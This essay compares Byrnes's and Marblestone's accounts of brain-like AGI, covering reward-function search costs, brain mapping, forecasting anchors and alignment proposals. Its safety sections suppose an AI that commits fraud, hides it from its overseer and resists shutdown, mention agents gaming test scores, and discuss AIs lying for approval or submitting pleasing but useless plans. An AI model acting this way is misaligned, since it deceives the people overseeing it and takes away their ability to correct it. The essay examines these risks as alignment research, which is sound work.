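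The comparison may make the later rewards seem less important than they are. A pretrained model can write as a patient nurse or as a swindler, and those rewards strongly influence which character the user encounters.

A brain-like learner might still be able to learn by imitation. Byrnes is right that a video of a dancer doesn't contain the commands her brain sent to her muscles, but a text does contain the letters another writer would have to type. Before giving the learner any rewards, an engineer could train it to type as people do, if its algorithm allowed that. It would then start out with some human habits, though it would also be less brain-like in Byrnes's sense.

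Those habits might not last. Byrnes expects that as training selects more heavily for success, human text will have less influence on how a system behaves. A learner that kept improving for years through its own experience could lose most of what it first copied. To keep it decent, the engineer would need a reward that still favoured decency after the learner had found more effective ways to reach its goals.

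## What does each answer imply for when brain-like AGI could arrive?

A developer who only wants a capable machine can build one before finding a reward function that makes it behave decently. Byrnes expects most researchers to build the learning subsystem, add the few drives it needs to become intelligent, and start work on compassion only once the machine is running. The arrival date therefore depends on how long it takes to build a reward function with just those few drives, and Byrnes and Marblestone in effect disagree about how many years that adds.

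Suppose researchers need *L* years to find the brain's learning algorithm, *R* years to find a reward function that makes it generally intelligent, and *D* years to scale up and train the result. They can only test a reward function properly on a working learner, so these stages mostly follow one another:

*wait = L + R + D*.

With made-up values of 12 years for *L* and 1 year for *D*, the wait is 13.5 years if someone finds the right drives in six months, and 23 years if finding them takes ten years. But if other researchers could work out the reward function from brains during the search for the algorithm, the ten years would overlap with the twelve and the wait would fall to 13 years.

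### Byrnes's forecast

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes guesses that AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away, but adds that nobody really knows. In 2022, he considered each stage separately. He thought researchers could plausibly reverse-engineer the learning subsystem within a decade or two, though it might take longer. He gave no timeline for the minimal reward function because it might take a couple of tries or be extremely hard. He thought the remaining engineering could take less than ten years, perhaps less than five.

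He bases his case for expecting the algorithm on the human brain. Its design has barely changed since people lived on the African savannah, and its instructions fit in a small genome. Yet people with that design invented farming, computers and rockets. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, so he thinks a fairly simple algorithm explains most of what it does.

Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for that algorithm. They have produced dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and their simulations can solve only toy problems. Byrnes compares this to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics whose proof might turn out to be elegant despite taking more than a century to find. The comparison is a fair reply to the objection that a simple algorithm would have been found by now, but it applies equally to reward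 functions, because a short one could also take a long time to find.

Byrnes thinks that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, it will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning a system far better than people at working things out in essentially every field. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about language models, researchers and AIs put in millions of person-years to cross the same gap. Byrnes expects the move from a system that seems irrelevant to superintelligence to take two years or less. He repeated this in early 2026 to Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, and said it didn't depend on AI improving its own design, because developers could speed up one human-level system and run a million copies.

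Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty comes before a brain-like system is useful, because it has to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. He reasons that an algorithm good enough to reach human understanding this way should surpass it with a little more training. A language model, by contrast, becomes useful early because it starts with what people have written, but then has trouble surpassing them. Anyone who expects slower progress from a brain-like system has to name a bottleneck that would hold it back for years after it becomes impressive, and Byrnes can't think of one.

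Marblestone's hypothesis suggests one way brain-like AGI could arrive gradually. A learner with ten of the brain's training signals might be good enough to sell but need a hundred times as much experience as a person. Its developers would then improve it by adding signals one by one over several years. Byrnes thinks that developers who got stuck could look up how the brain solves the problem in some 100,000 neuroscience papers. These would help more with hunger, which biologists have studied in detail, than with the signals that set up the learning subsystem, which no one can yet identify.

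Byrnes told Shapira that the reinforcement learning in such a system could be quite ordinary, and the improvement would come from a better learning algorithm and a better model of the world. He wouldn't go into detail because he doesn't think people are ready for this kind of AI. Withholding the details is responsible if he is right, but it means outsiders can't check much of his claim.

### What would a search cost?

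In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone explains that he has held his view of the brain's training signals since 2016, but he still has no list of them. Engineers who needed those signals might have to test candidates, and a rough calculation shows how many they could test.

Assume that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication, and that an artificial learner needs as many. Assume also that it has to live for 10⁹ seconds before anyone can judge its reward function. That is almost 32 years, which is long for a childhood, but stopping at 18 would save less than half. One upbringing then takes

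*10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations*.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, in one of the largest training runs of 2025. The same computation would be enough for 500 upbringings, so engineers could try 500 reward functions once each.

The figure of 10¹⁵ is very uncertain. Joe Carlsmith, who reviewed the evidence for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ was plausible. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to need a thousand times less training computation than language models did in 2022. If he means models like GPT-4, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, one upbringing would take 2 × 10²². The table shows how many reward functions engineers could test under each assumption with one Grok 4-sized budget. The last column treats a reward function as a set of drives that are either on or off,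 and gives the largest number of drives for which engineers could test every combination.

| Assumption | Operations per upbringing | Reward functions tried | Drives tested in every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second | 10²⁶ | 5 | 2 |
| Brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second | 10²⁴ | 500 | 8 |
| Byrnes's guess, compared with GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² | 25,000 | 14 |
| Brain performs 10¹³ operations a second | 10²² | 50,000 | 15 |

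Each extra drive doubles the number of combinations, so cutting the resources needed for an upbringing by a factor of 50, as in the third row, lets the search cover only six more drives. Real drives also have strengths and start times, which multiply the combinations further.

Drives interact, as the rewards for eating and for opening boxes did in Singh and colleagues' experiment, so engineers couldn't test them just by leaving out one at a time. Even that would take 1,000 upbringings for a thousand drives, or two Grok 4 budgets.

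The search took 10.8 million lifetimes. If each lifetime takes 10²⁴ operations, the search would need about 22,000 times Grok 4's compute budget. If Byrnes's competent researcher succeeds on the second try, the search will use less than 0.5 per cent of Grok 4's budget. So the computation needed could be trivial or prohibitive, depending on how much guidance engineers have before they start.

The search would also take time. A thousand processors, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, could finish one upbringing in 12 days if the work can be divided among them. Byrnes expects training from birth to adult ability to take perhaps a couple of weeks. Engineers could run many upbringings side by side, but if each round of tests depended on the results of the last, they could complete only about 26 two-week rounds a year.

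### Ways to make it cheaper

Engineers could begin with something closer to a mouse. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 1/1,200 as many as a person, and grows up in about two months. If computation scales with the number of neurons, a mouse's upbringing takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The computation used to train Grok 4 would be enough for about 120 million mouse upbringings, and a search as large as Singh and colleagues' would use less than a tenth of that computation.

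Marblestone thinks a mouse's cortex is much like a person's, so signals that help a small learner might also help a large one. But engineers can't use a mouse-sized learner to test whether a drive to listen to speech will help, because it will never learn to talk. Singh and colleagues found that the best reward depends on how well the agent learns. A small learner would therefore be most useful for ruling out rewards that fail at any size, such as a form of curiosity that leaves the learner stuck in front of a television.

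Engineers could also reduce the total experience needed by stopping bad upbringings early. Suppose they start with 1,024 reward functions and give each learner about 11 days of experience. They keep the better half, start those learners again with twice as much experience, and repeat until one learner gets the full 32 years. Each round uses as much experience as one full upbringing, so all 11 rounds use as much as 11 upbringings instead of 1,024.

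This works only if early results predict later ones. In the version of Singh and colleagues' experiment with no food in the first half of life, no agent had eaten by the halfway point. All the reward functions would have scored equally badly in a test then, including the one that had led its agent to learn to open boxes. Engineers would need to measure what a young learner has learned as well as what it has achieved.

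Language models can also suggest better candidates. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 read the code for simulated robot tasks and write several reward functions for each. They trained a robot with each function, gave GPT-4 the results, and asked for improvements. GPT-4's reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of the 29 tasks. This is good evidence that the search needn't be blind. But each task had a clear measure of success and a short training time, and training a general intelligence would offer neither.

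A search can go faster still if it calculates how to improve a reward function instead of guessing. Zheng, Oh and colleagues did this for small grid worlds in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020). Their method calculated how a slight change to each number in the reward function would have affected an agent's score over its whole lifetime, then adjusted all the numbers at once. The resulting rewards taught agents when to explore and also helped agents that learned in a different way. A method like this could handle thousands of numbers, which trial and error couldn't. However, tracing a reward's effect through a lifetime gets harder as the lifetime gets longer, and nobody has done it for anything like a childhood.

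Engineers can use similar methods to search for the learning algorithm itself. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar, Singh, Silver and colleagues let many agents play different games while another network controlled how the agents learned. The researchers adjusted that network to raise the agents' scores. The resulting learning rule beat human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and also worked well on games not used in the search.

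The games still supplied the rewards, so this work shortens *L* rather than *R*. It might shorten *R* indirectly, because a better learner may need fewer extra rewards. But a rule discovered this way need not resemble the brain's, so the signals that evolution tuned for brains might not suit it.

### What Cotra's anchors assumed

Forecasters had tried to estimate evolution's contribution before. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when AI might transform the economy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when someone could afford it. She used several biological comparisons, which she called anchors. Their estimates differ enormously because they rest on different assumptions about which part of evolution's work engineers would have to repeat.

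Her lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ operations a brain performs during one upbringing. It assumes that engineers already have everything evolution supplied, including a learning algorithm and training signals as good as a child's, and only have to run the training.

Her genome anchor assumes that engineers have to find as much information as the genome contains. It is based on a network with about 750 million adjustable numbers, roughly one for each byte in the genome, trained on tasks that each take a very long time to give a result. Training it would take roughly 10³³ operations. Her evolution anchor assumes that engineers have to repeat the computation done by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. That would take about 10⁴¹ operations, or 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4.

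Byrnes's view is closest to the lifetime anchor. He criticised the genome anchor when the report came out, and in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) he refers readers to his argument that a genome resembles a program's source code. Engineers usually write source code by thinking about it rather than by training it, so they needn't repeat evolution's search. This argument is convincing for parts that engineers understand, such as a simple curiosity reward, but they may need trial and error for a signal that nobody understands.

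None of these anchors quite matches Marblestone's hypothesis, in which engineers would have to find perhaps a thousand lines of reward code and the AI could learn the rest within a lifetime. Finding that code would take 10²⁴ operations per try. A search with as many lifetimes as Singh and colleagues used would take about 10³¹ operations, much closer to the genome anchor than to the lifetime anchor.

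Cotra gave the lifetime anchor 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast, and the genome and evolution anchors 10 per cent each. Most of the rest went to estimates based on how neural networks had scaled. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, partly because AI had improved faster than she expected.

For GPT-4 in 2022, OpenAI used about 20 times as much computation as the raw lifetime figure, and xAI later used about 500 times that figure for Grok 4, but neither model could do everything a person can. A lifetime's worth of computation evidently isn't enough with the methods that companies use. This is consistent with Byrnes's view that they use the wrong algorithm, but it means he can't blame the wait on a shortage of computers.

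Cotra also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two or three years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that this halving takes about eight months for language models. Byrnes finds the usual story about this progress somewhat misleading, and argues that whatever is true in it comes from language models' heavy use of data and computation. If he is right, neither figure helps much in predicting how quickly a brain-like learner would improve.

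### Reading the answer from a brain

Marblestone would rather map brains than search for their reward functions by trial and error. He told Patel that, according to a Wellcome Trust report, the first complete mouse connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which) would cost several billion dollars. E11 Bio, a non-profit that Convergent Research helped set up, is one of the groups trying to cut this to the low tens of millions.

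A human brain is about 1,000 times bigger than a mouse's, so if mapping a mouse brain cost 10 to 30 million dollars, simple scaling suggests a human brain would cost 10 to 30 billion. Marblestone doesn't think researchers need to map every neuron. He would map a whole mouse brain, a human steering subsystem, and the brains of several other mammals with different social instincts, for between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars in total. Researchers could then compare a mouse with a shrew and a small monkey to see which circuits vary with the animals' social lives.

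The savings would come from a different kind of microscope. Connectome researchers usually cut the brain into very thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope, which shows the edges of cells but few of the molecules inside. E11 Bio uses light, which does less damage, so its researchers can wash the tissue and examine delicate molecules. Their maps should show what type each cell is and which molecules are at each connection. Marblestone hopes costs will fall as they did for DNA sequencing. The first human genome cost about $3 billion, and by his account the price then dropped about a million-fold in ten years.

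When Marblestone spoke to Patel in December 2025, a complete mouse connectome was still a plan without secure funding. Philanthropists had paid for E11 Bio's work so far, the US National Science Foundation had just invited proposals for laboratories that might take on such a project, and Marblestone had heard rumours of new companies. The maps finished by then were much smaller. In 2024, the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, roughly one five-hundredth of the animal's brain. Visual cortex is part of the learning subsystem, so this map provides little evidence about where rewards come from.

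Even a complete wiring map wouldn't be enough to explain how a brain works. Researchers published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and nobody can yet predict all its behaviour from the map. A wiring map doesn't directly show how strong each connection is or what each neuron responds to. It might show that a cluster of cells in the hypothalamus connects to dopamine neurons, but researchers would need an experiment to find out whether the cluster detects a friend, a smell or a full stomach. The MICrONS team dealt with this by recording about 75,000 neurons in a mouse while it watched videos, then mapping the tissue.

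Patel pointed out that AI researchers can read every weight in a language model and still can't say why it is intelligent. Marblestone replied that they do understand the model in another sense, because they know its architecture, learning rule and training signals. He wants to describe the brain in those terms, without explaining every circuit it has learned. He thinks a map of the brain would rule out many theories at once. It might show, for example, how many kinds of dopamine signal the brain has, or whether the frontal cortex connects to hearing areas in the same way as to visual areas. Answering such basic questions with separate experiments takes a very long time.

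This answer is reasonable and should work best for the steering subsystem. Innate circuits are much the same in every member of a species, so researchers can check one animal against another, whereas two animals will have learned different things.

Marblestone thinks the whole programme could take about ten years, but only with "a really big push". He guesses that transformative AI is also around ten years away. He accepts that mapping wouldn't be very useful if AI arrived within two or three years, as in *AI 2027*. A map finished in time could shorten *L* as well as *R*, because a map that shows the brain's training signals might also help reveal its learning rule.

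### What if language models get there first?

Both men could be right about brains, but their answers may have little bearing on when AGI arrives. If language models become generally intelligent first, AGI will have been built with a short reward function and a huge amount of human text, regardless of how evolution built brains.

Shapira pressed Byrnes on this point in early 2026. Shapira, a career software engineer, now hardly looked at his own code because an AI agent could change it faster than he could read it. He expected language models to take over whole jobs before any new kind of AI appeared. Byrnes conceded that he would probably have been surprised by how much the models could do. He also said he had been wrong to predict a "plateau", because he actually expects the models to keep improving but never match people in certain respects.

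The ability that matters most to Byrnes is building new ideas on other new ideas for years. People invented language, mathematics and science over thousands of years without anyone giving them training data. Byrnes thinks a million language models sealed in a data centre for a century couldn't do the same. They can keep a new idea in their working context, but he argues that a whole new field of knowledge would have to go into their weights. He also argues that nobody knows how to keep updating those weights without either human data or a very different kind of training.

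Nobody can run that experiment. He suggested a smaller one, in which someone spends a year inventing an odd programming language and never puts it online. He guessed that an AI agent would be worse at using it than its inventor. That guess is testable, but the contest isn't very fair, because the inventor has had a year of practice.

Newer results mostly count against the idea that language models can't cope with unfamiliar tasks. The organisation METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Shapira mentioned a figure of 14 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said it could no longer measure such models reliably with its tasks. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are also evidence that language models can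 handle unfamiliar tasks.

These results don't settle Byrnes's claim, because even a 16-hour task is very short compared with a year of learning on the job. But language models have improved so quickly that a forecast based only on brain-like AGI now seems too narrow. Marblestone makes no strong claim that language models will fall short. He hesitates mainly because they are so unlike brains.

Language models could also bring brain-like AGI closer by doing some of the research. Byrnes expects them to be useful tools, like a search engine or a programming library, but not to invent the new algorithm. If he is underestimating them, they could greatly shorten *L* by reading the neuroscience literature and testing ideas on small learners. They would help less with *R* if Marblestone is right, because a million AI researchers with a million promising reward functions would still need enough computation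 to train a learner with each one.

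## What does each answer imply for safety?

If a few simple drives are enough to train a general intelligence, developers could have one running before anyone knows how to make it care about people. Byrnes expects this to happen, and his argument has four premises:

1. A brain-like system needs only a minimal reward function to become capable.
2. It won't care about people unless its reward function includes something like human social drives.
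3. Nobody knows how those drives work.
4. Developers can build capable systems, and profit from them, without finding out.

If all four stay true for long enough, the first capable brain-like systems will be indifferent to people. How long that is depends on the first premise. Suppose it takes 18 years to work out a reward function for compassion. With the made-up numbers from the last section, if researchers find the minimal drives in six months, a capable system arrives after 13.5 years, four and a half years before the compassion function is ready. If they need ten years, it arrives after 23 years, five years after the function is ready. A minimal reward function that is hard to find would therefore give safety researchers more time, even if the reason it was hard to find had nothing to do with kindness.

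### Does each premise hold?

Marblestone's hunch counts against the first premise, and Byrnes himself isn't sure what a minimal reward function would contain.

In support of the second, Byrnes points out that nobody can argue a person into caring from nothing. Suppose a stranger tells you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears because there aren't any in there yet. However many reasons like this he gives, you won't want to do it until he connects it to something you already care about. High-functioning sociopaths can often say correctly what would be fair or honourable, but this doesn't motivate them. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others accidentally taught them to fake empathy better.

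In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that an AI without social drives would be dangerous. An AI that founds companies and runs them for years can't be choosing its actions at random, so it must either copy people who know how to do it or search for actions that will achieve its goal. Such a search can select any action that works. If the goal is a happy customer, drugging the customer counts as a solution unless the AI also has some reason not to.

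This is a good argument that a capable planner needs a reason to care about people, but that reason may not have to resemble a human drive. Byrnes accepts that an invented drive, unlike any found in animals, might be very good for safety. Nobody knows how to write the most obvious one, a drive to do whatever the supervisor wants.

The third premise is true today but could become false. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that hardly anyone is looking for the answer. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Researchers who apply neuroscience to AI mostly ignore the hypothalamus and brainstem. This neglect is bad news if someone finds the brain's learning algorithm soon, but it also means a modest effort might discover a lot.

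The main reason to believe the fourth is financial. Byrnes asks readers to imagine hiring unlimited copies of Jeff Bezos for a dollar an hour. A company that could sell such copies is unlikely to wait for a theory of compassion. Customers wouldn't want copies that lie to them, so the company would have some reason to work on honesty, but only the kind customers can check.

When Shapira pressed Byrnes for his probability of doom in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* (2026), Byrnes said 90 per cent if he had to pick a number. If that estimate depended only on these four premises, and they were independent, he would have to be about 97 per cent sure of each, and he isn't that sure of the first. But he also expects danger from language models if developers change them enough to reach superintelligence, so his estimate doesn't depend on this argument alone.

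### Paying an AI by its bank balance

Byrnes imagines kidnapping a machine-learning researcher and forcing him to build an AI that makes a bank balance grow. The researcher's code would almost certainly contain a reward such as

*r = balance tonight − balance last night*.

Byrnes thinks this would work for a while, and the researcher would publish his results and get a promotion. A sale with a $500 profit earns a reward of 500. A beginner can raise the balance only in ordinary ways, so it learns to set prices, chase invoices and drop products that don't sell.

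Then the system discovers loans. Suppose it can borrow $1 million today and has to repay $1.05 million in a year, and *γ*, the number that makes distant rewards count for less, is 0.999 per day. The repayment counts as only

*0.999³⁶⁵ × $1,050,000 ≈ $729,000*,

so the loan looks $271,000 better than doing nothing, which is as good as about 540 sales. The researcher can fix this by subtracting debts from the balance. A more skilful system might next break into the bank's website and add $10 million to the account. He can add a penalty for that too, but it will apply only when somebody notices.

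The researcher can recover from each of these failures as long as he can correct the system. But if he would reverse a $10 million fraud, the system gains up to $10 million by keeping him from finding out. Once it plans well enough, it has a similar reason to stop him from switching it off. The reward function had this fault from the beginning, but the researcher didn't see it because the system wasn't yet capable enough to exploit it.

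The story assumes that the system comes to want a higher balance. A learner's values can differ from its reward function, as they do in people who refuse addictive drugs, so the system might come to value honest trading for its own sake. But the reward is the same for honest and dishonest gains, so the researcher would have no good reason to rely on the system becoming honest.

### If intelligence needs social signals

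The outlook for safety may be more hopeful if Marblestone's hunch is right. In Asterisk, he describes the brain's training signals as "much more diverse, elaborate, and species specific" than those in AI. Some of them may be social signals that help a child learn from other people. If developers couldn't train an efficient learner without such signals, they would have to solve part of the safety problem before they could sell one, because they would need to connect rewards to learned concepts such as "person" and "pleased". They would also notice many faults in the social signals, because a machine with faulty ones would learn badly from its teachers.

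How much this would improve safety depends on which social signals help with learning. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes four rewards that he thinks explain a lot of human social behaviour.

| What the other person is doing | If the learner likes the person | If the learner dislikes the person |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling good or bad about something else | Sympathy Reward: wants the person to be happy | Schadenfreude Reward: wants the person to suffer |
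| Thinking about the learner | Approval Reward: wants the person to think well of it | Provocation Reward: wants to pick a fight |

Approval Reward seems the most useful for learning. A boy who wants to impress his piano teacher will practise, whether or not he cares if she is happy. But Byrnes thinks the same reward produces status-seeking, and a machine that learned quickly because it wanted admiration might also lie to get it. Sociopaths are also a warning, since they learn a great deal from people without feeling the usual sympathy for them.

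Byrnes's idea that sympathy and the desire for approval come from the same innate circuits is a better reason for hope. If he is right, a developer who copied those circuits to make a machine seek approval would also give it some sympathy.

A developer who rebuilt the innate social circuits might not gain much safety from them. Byrnes's example of Phoebe, who reacts strongly to eye contact and weakly to everything else, shows how one setting of the circuits could produce a great desire for admiration and little compassion. A developer who adjusted them until the machine learned as fast as possible could arrive at Phoebe's setting without meaning to. She might also switch off the social signals once the machine had learned enough to teach itself, just as Byrnes expects engineers to switch off curiosity.

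In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes describes the hypothalamus and brainstem as many small components, each with a specific job. That would make it easier for developers to leave out the components that don't help with learning. If intelligence needs social signals, developers would probably end up with much of the machinery for compassion, but they would still have to want a compassionate machine.

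### Pope, Belrose and Hawkins

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that kindness needs such special machinery. He thinks people form their values much as AI models already learn, by a fairly simple process that combines a lot of prediction with a little reinforcement. In 2023, he put the chance of AI doom at about 5 per cent.

Pope explains his view with ice cream. Evolution gave people circuits that reward sugar, fat and salt. When someone eats ice cream, these circuits respond and she becomes keener to find more. Without that reward, she would never have formed the preference. Pope concludes that engineers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits this isn't easy, especially when the reward comes from a trained network that its makers don't fully understand.

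It is good advice, but the researcher with the bank account can't follow it, because his code rewards every fraud he fails to notice. A system that plans ahead to increase the balance might also decide to hack before it had ever tried hacking, just as someone can want a holiday on an island she has never visited because she expects it to have things she already likes.

Byrnes also thinks that a simple process doesn't help until somebody knows what it is. That is true, but a simple process should be easier to find, especially when engineers can repeat a learner's upbringing.

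Pope and Nora Belrose argued in an essay that AI is easy to control. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes replied that nearly the whole essay would have to be discarded if developers trained future AI very differently from today's language models. Belrose, speaking for herself, flatly denied this. She thinks the arguments hold as long as engineers use "white-box" methods, which adjust the numbers inside a system directly, instead of relying on external rewards and punishments.

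Engineers have far more access to an AI's internals than parents have to a child's brain, but they also need to know which way to adjust the AI's parameters. If a researcher used a white-box method to train a system with a bank balance as the reward, the system would get better at stealing.

Jeff Hawkins, who studies the cortex and wants to build AI on the same principles, sees little danger in doing so. In his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that the cortex learns a model of the world but has no goals of its own. He attributes greed and the fear of death to what he calls the old brain, so he doesn't think a machine modelled on the cortex would have them.

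As Byrnes paraphrases him, Hawkins thinks a cortex by itself is like a map on a table, which won't do anything dangerous. Byrnes largely agrees. But Hawkins also expects future machines to have something in place of the old brain, and Byrnes complains that Hawkins says very little about how to design it. This criticism seems fair, because a company that bought Hawkins's artificial cortex would want it to do something, and could easily add a reward for increasing the company's bank balance.

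Another suggestion, which wouldn't require any compassion, is to make an AI averse to risk, so that it prefers a small certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. The idea comes from the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, and a commenter on Byrnes's notes recommended it.

Byrnes tested it by imagining that a company offers such an AI $500 for a plan to stop some other company's dangerous AI. The AI has three options:

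- It can rebel, with a 50 per cent chance of ruling the universe and a 50 per cent chance of disaster.
- It can write a pleasing plan that won't work, which earns the $500 for certain before disaster comes.
- It can write an honest plan. If people accept it, the AI gets the $500 and survives. If they reject it, the AI gets nothing and disaster comes.

Since ruling the universe is worth more to the AI than $500, the honest plan can't beat rebellion unless people are more than 50 per cent likely to accept it. If the AI cares enough about a guaranteed $500 to give up on rebellion, the same preference favours the pleasing plan. The commenter disagreed and thought the AI would settle for reducing the risk. Byrnes's example shows why risk aversion would be a poor substitute for caring about the outcome, though it doesn't count against using risk aversion for tasks that people can check.

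### Does pretraining already supply decent motives?

Language models learn from human writing and mostly behave well, so some people think pretraining has already solved much of the problem. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explains how this could be true of one model but less true of its successors.

Here is his explanation with made-up numbers. After pretraining, 60 per cent of a model's behaviour is decent and will stay decent, 1 per cent is decent only until the model gets a chance to exploit someone, and 39 per cent is rude or incoherent. Rewards from human judgments get rid of the 39 per cent. The judges can't tell the two kinds of decent behaviour apart, so the ratio between them stays at 60 to 1, and the model seems nice because it mostly is. Rewards for checked answers then favour whatever succeeds. If they make the exploitative kind three times as common relative to the lasting kind,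 the ratio falls to 20 to 1. A brain-like AGI that learned only from its own rewards would never have had the 60 per cent that came from pretraining.

Commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that a language model might become a powerful planner and keep the human-like goals it had learned by imitation. Byrnes replied that a model that went on inventing things for centuries would have to choose which new ideas to keep by whether they worked, and the influence of human writing would gradually fade. One commenter answered that people also keep ideas that work, but their social instincts stop them from becoming ruthless. If a model had acquired something similar from human writing, that might stop it too.

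This is a good objection, and Byrnes's notes strengthen it. He hopes that a brain-like AGI with decent values would use its foresight to preserve them. If foresight can preserve values that came from a reward function, it might also preserve values that came from imitation, provided they are strong enough by the time the model can plan that far ahead. But this argument gives no reason to worry less about a system that never imitated anyone.

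Shapira told Byrnes that AI agents had turned out friendlier than he expected. He once thought that even a request for a cup of coffee might make an AI try to reorganise the universe, but his coding agents do the job and wait for the next one. However, some agents in 2026 pursued high test scores in ways their developers hadn't intended. Both observations are weak evidence about brain-like systems, because these agents learned most of their behaviour from human writing, using algorithms quite unlike those Byrnes expects such systems to use. The pursuit of scores fits Byrnes's worry about rewarding success, but it doesn't show what a learner without pretraining would do.

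### A reward function with sympathy and pride

In his 2026 notes, Byrnes imagines that someone has found the cortex's learning algorithm and has a powerful, ruthless system in the laboratory. Other groups are at most a year or two behind. The programmers ask him what reward function to use.

Byrnes would start with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the two hostile rewards. In his rule for compassion and spite, one number is positive for friends and negative for enemies, so an engineer could keep it positive. But the learner understands other people's feelings partly by briefly simulating them, so if it has never felt spite, it may fail to recognise it. Byrnes thinks engineers might need to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

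Sympathy by itself would be dangerous. An AGI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would prevent this by making the AGI proud of being honest and of respecting what people want.

That pride might depend on the fear of getting caught, which a superintelligence could outgrow. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed, even if the other person wouldn't much mind. But he is hardly bothered by annoying people in public when he is sure he is right. He concludes that his honesty comes mainly from pride in being honest, and that this kind of pride could survive a great increase in power, but only if engineers set it up correctly. His account of his own motives is weak evidence for this, especially since he has never had much power over anyone.

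The two rewards could also conflict. An AGI might follow every social norm while slowly changing the norms until people accepted the heroin. Byrnes reasons that a very strong Sympathy Reward would overwhelm everything else and a very weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should work. This doesn't follow, because the reward could go from too weak to too strong without being right at any strength in between. He agrees that the argument isn't conclusive.

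Byrnes illustrates his idea of where pride comes from with Bob, who is proud of knowing about wine. Bob might have taken up wine because people he admires love it. Or he might have loved the taste first, come to admire other people who know about wine, and then felt proud of being like them. Byrnes prefers the second route for an AGI. A machine that learned honesty by seeking a particular person's approval would probably learn to seem honest first, since that earns the approval.

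He would therefore give the AGI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, and hope it came to take pride in finding the truth and telling people. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would read everything, think about how to protect the world from dangerous AI, and explain the options to people, who would decide what to do.

Byrnes prefers this to an AGI that solves the problem by itself, because a mistake in its values would matter more if it acted alone. An obedient assistant would probably flatter people instead of pressing an unwelcome point. But he says of his own plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail". The weakest part of the plan is getting from an AGI that enjoys the truth to one that tells it. Plenty of curious people lie, and Byrnes is still unsure what happens in the brains of curious people who don't.

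He also leaves two dilemmas unsolved. The first is whether to keep training the AGI's gut reactions. Suppose it learns to feel good when people smile. If engineers let those reactions keep updating, someone may invent a device that makes people smile while they suffer, and the AGI will learn to like the device. If engineers freeze the reactions, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing while the reactions stay the same. It might meet people who exist as software and have no faces, and its reactions might not apply to them.

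The second dilemma is whether to fix the AGI's values permanently. If engineers fix a value such as "torture is bad", they rule out moral progress, and the AGI may fail when the world changes. If they don't, nobody can predict what the AGI's values will be in a thousand years.

Byrnes tentatively chooses to keep updating the reactions and leave the values open, because that is how people already live. People's values drift too, but the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because an AI might be able to impose its changed values on everyone else, which no single person can do.

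### What to study and what to publish

If Byrnes is right about the minimal reward function, researchers have to finish their work on compassion before someone finds the cortex's learning algorithm. He wants a field of reward function design, with brain maps and experiments to test guesses like his. He plans to study personality next. He thinks people have much the same drives in different strengths, and that some combinations produce scrupulous truth-tellers while others produce bullies. Engineers could use a theory of how the strengths of these drives shape adult personality to choose which settings to try.

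If Marblestone's hunch is right, there is an additional reason to do much the same research on the steering subsystem. Companies would have to understand the brain's training signals to make their machines learn efficiently, so they might pay for work that safety researchers can't afford. That work would also bring AGI closer.

A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* adds that language-model researchers have a similar gap, because they mostly study the effects of the few rewards companies already use and seldom try different ones. Better theories of reward could therefore be useful whichever kind of AI is built first.

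Byrnes's and Marblestone's views lead to different advice about publishing neuroscience. If Byrnes is right, the cortex's learning algorithm is the dangerous discovery, because anyone who had it could add simple rewards for curiosity and for making money. A paper on how the hypothalamus makes being with other people pleasant would be fairly safe to publish, since developers don't need it to build a capable machine. If Marblestone is right, the algorithm would be less dangerous without the reward signals that go with it. Publishing a full list of those signals would then call for more caution, and the hypothalamus paper might describe one of them.

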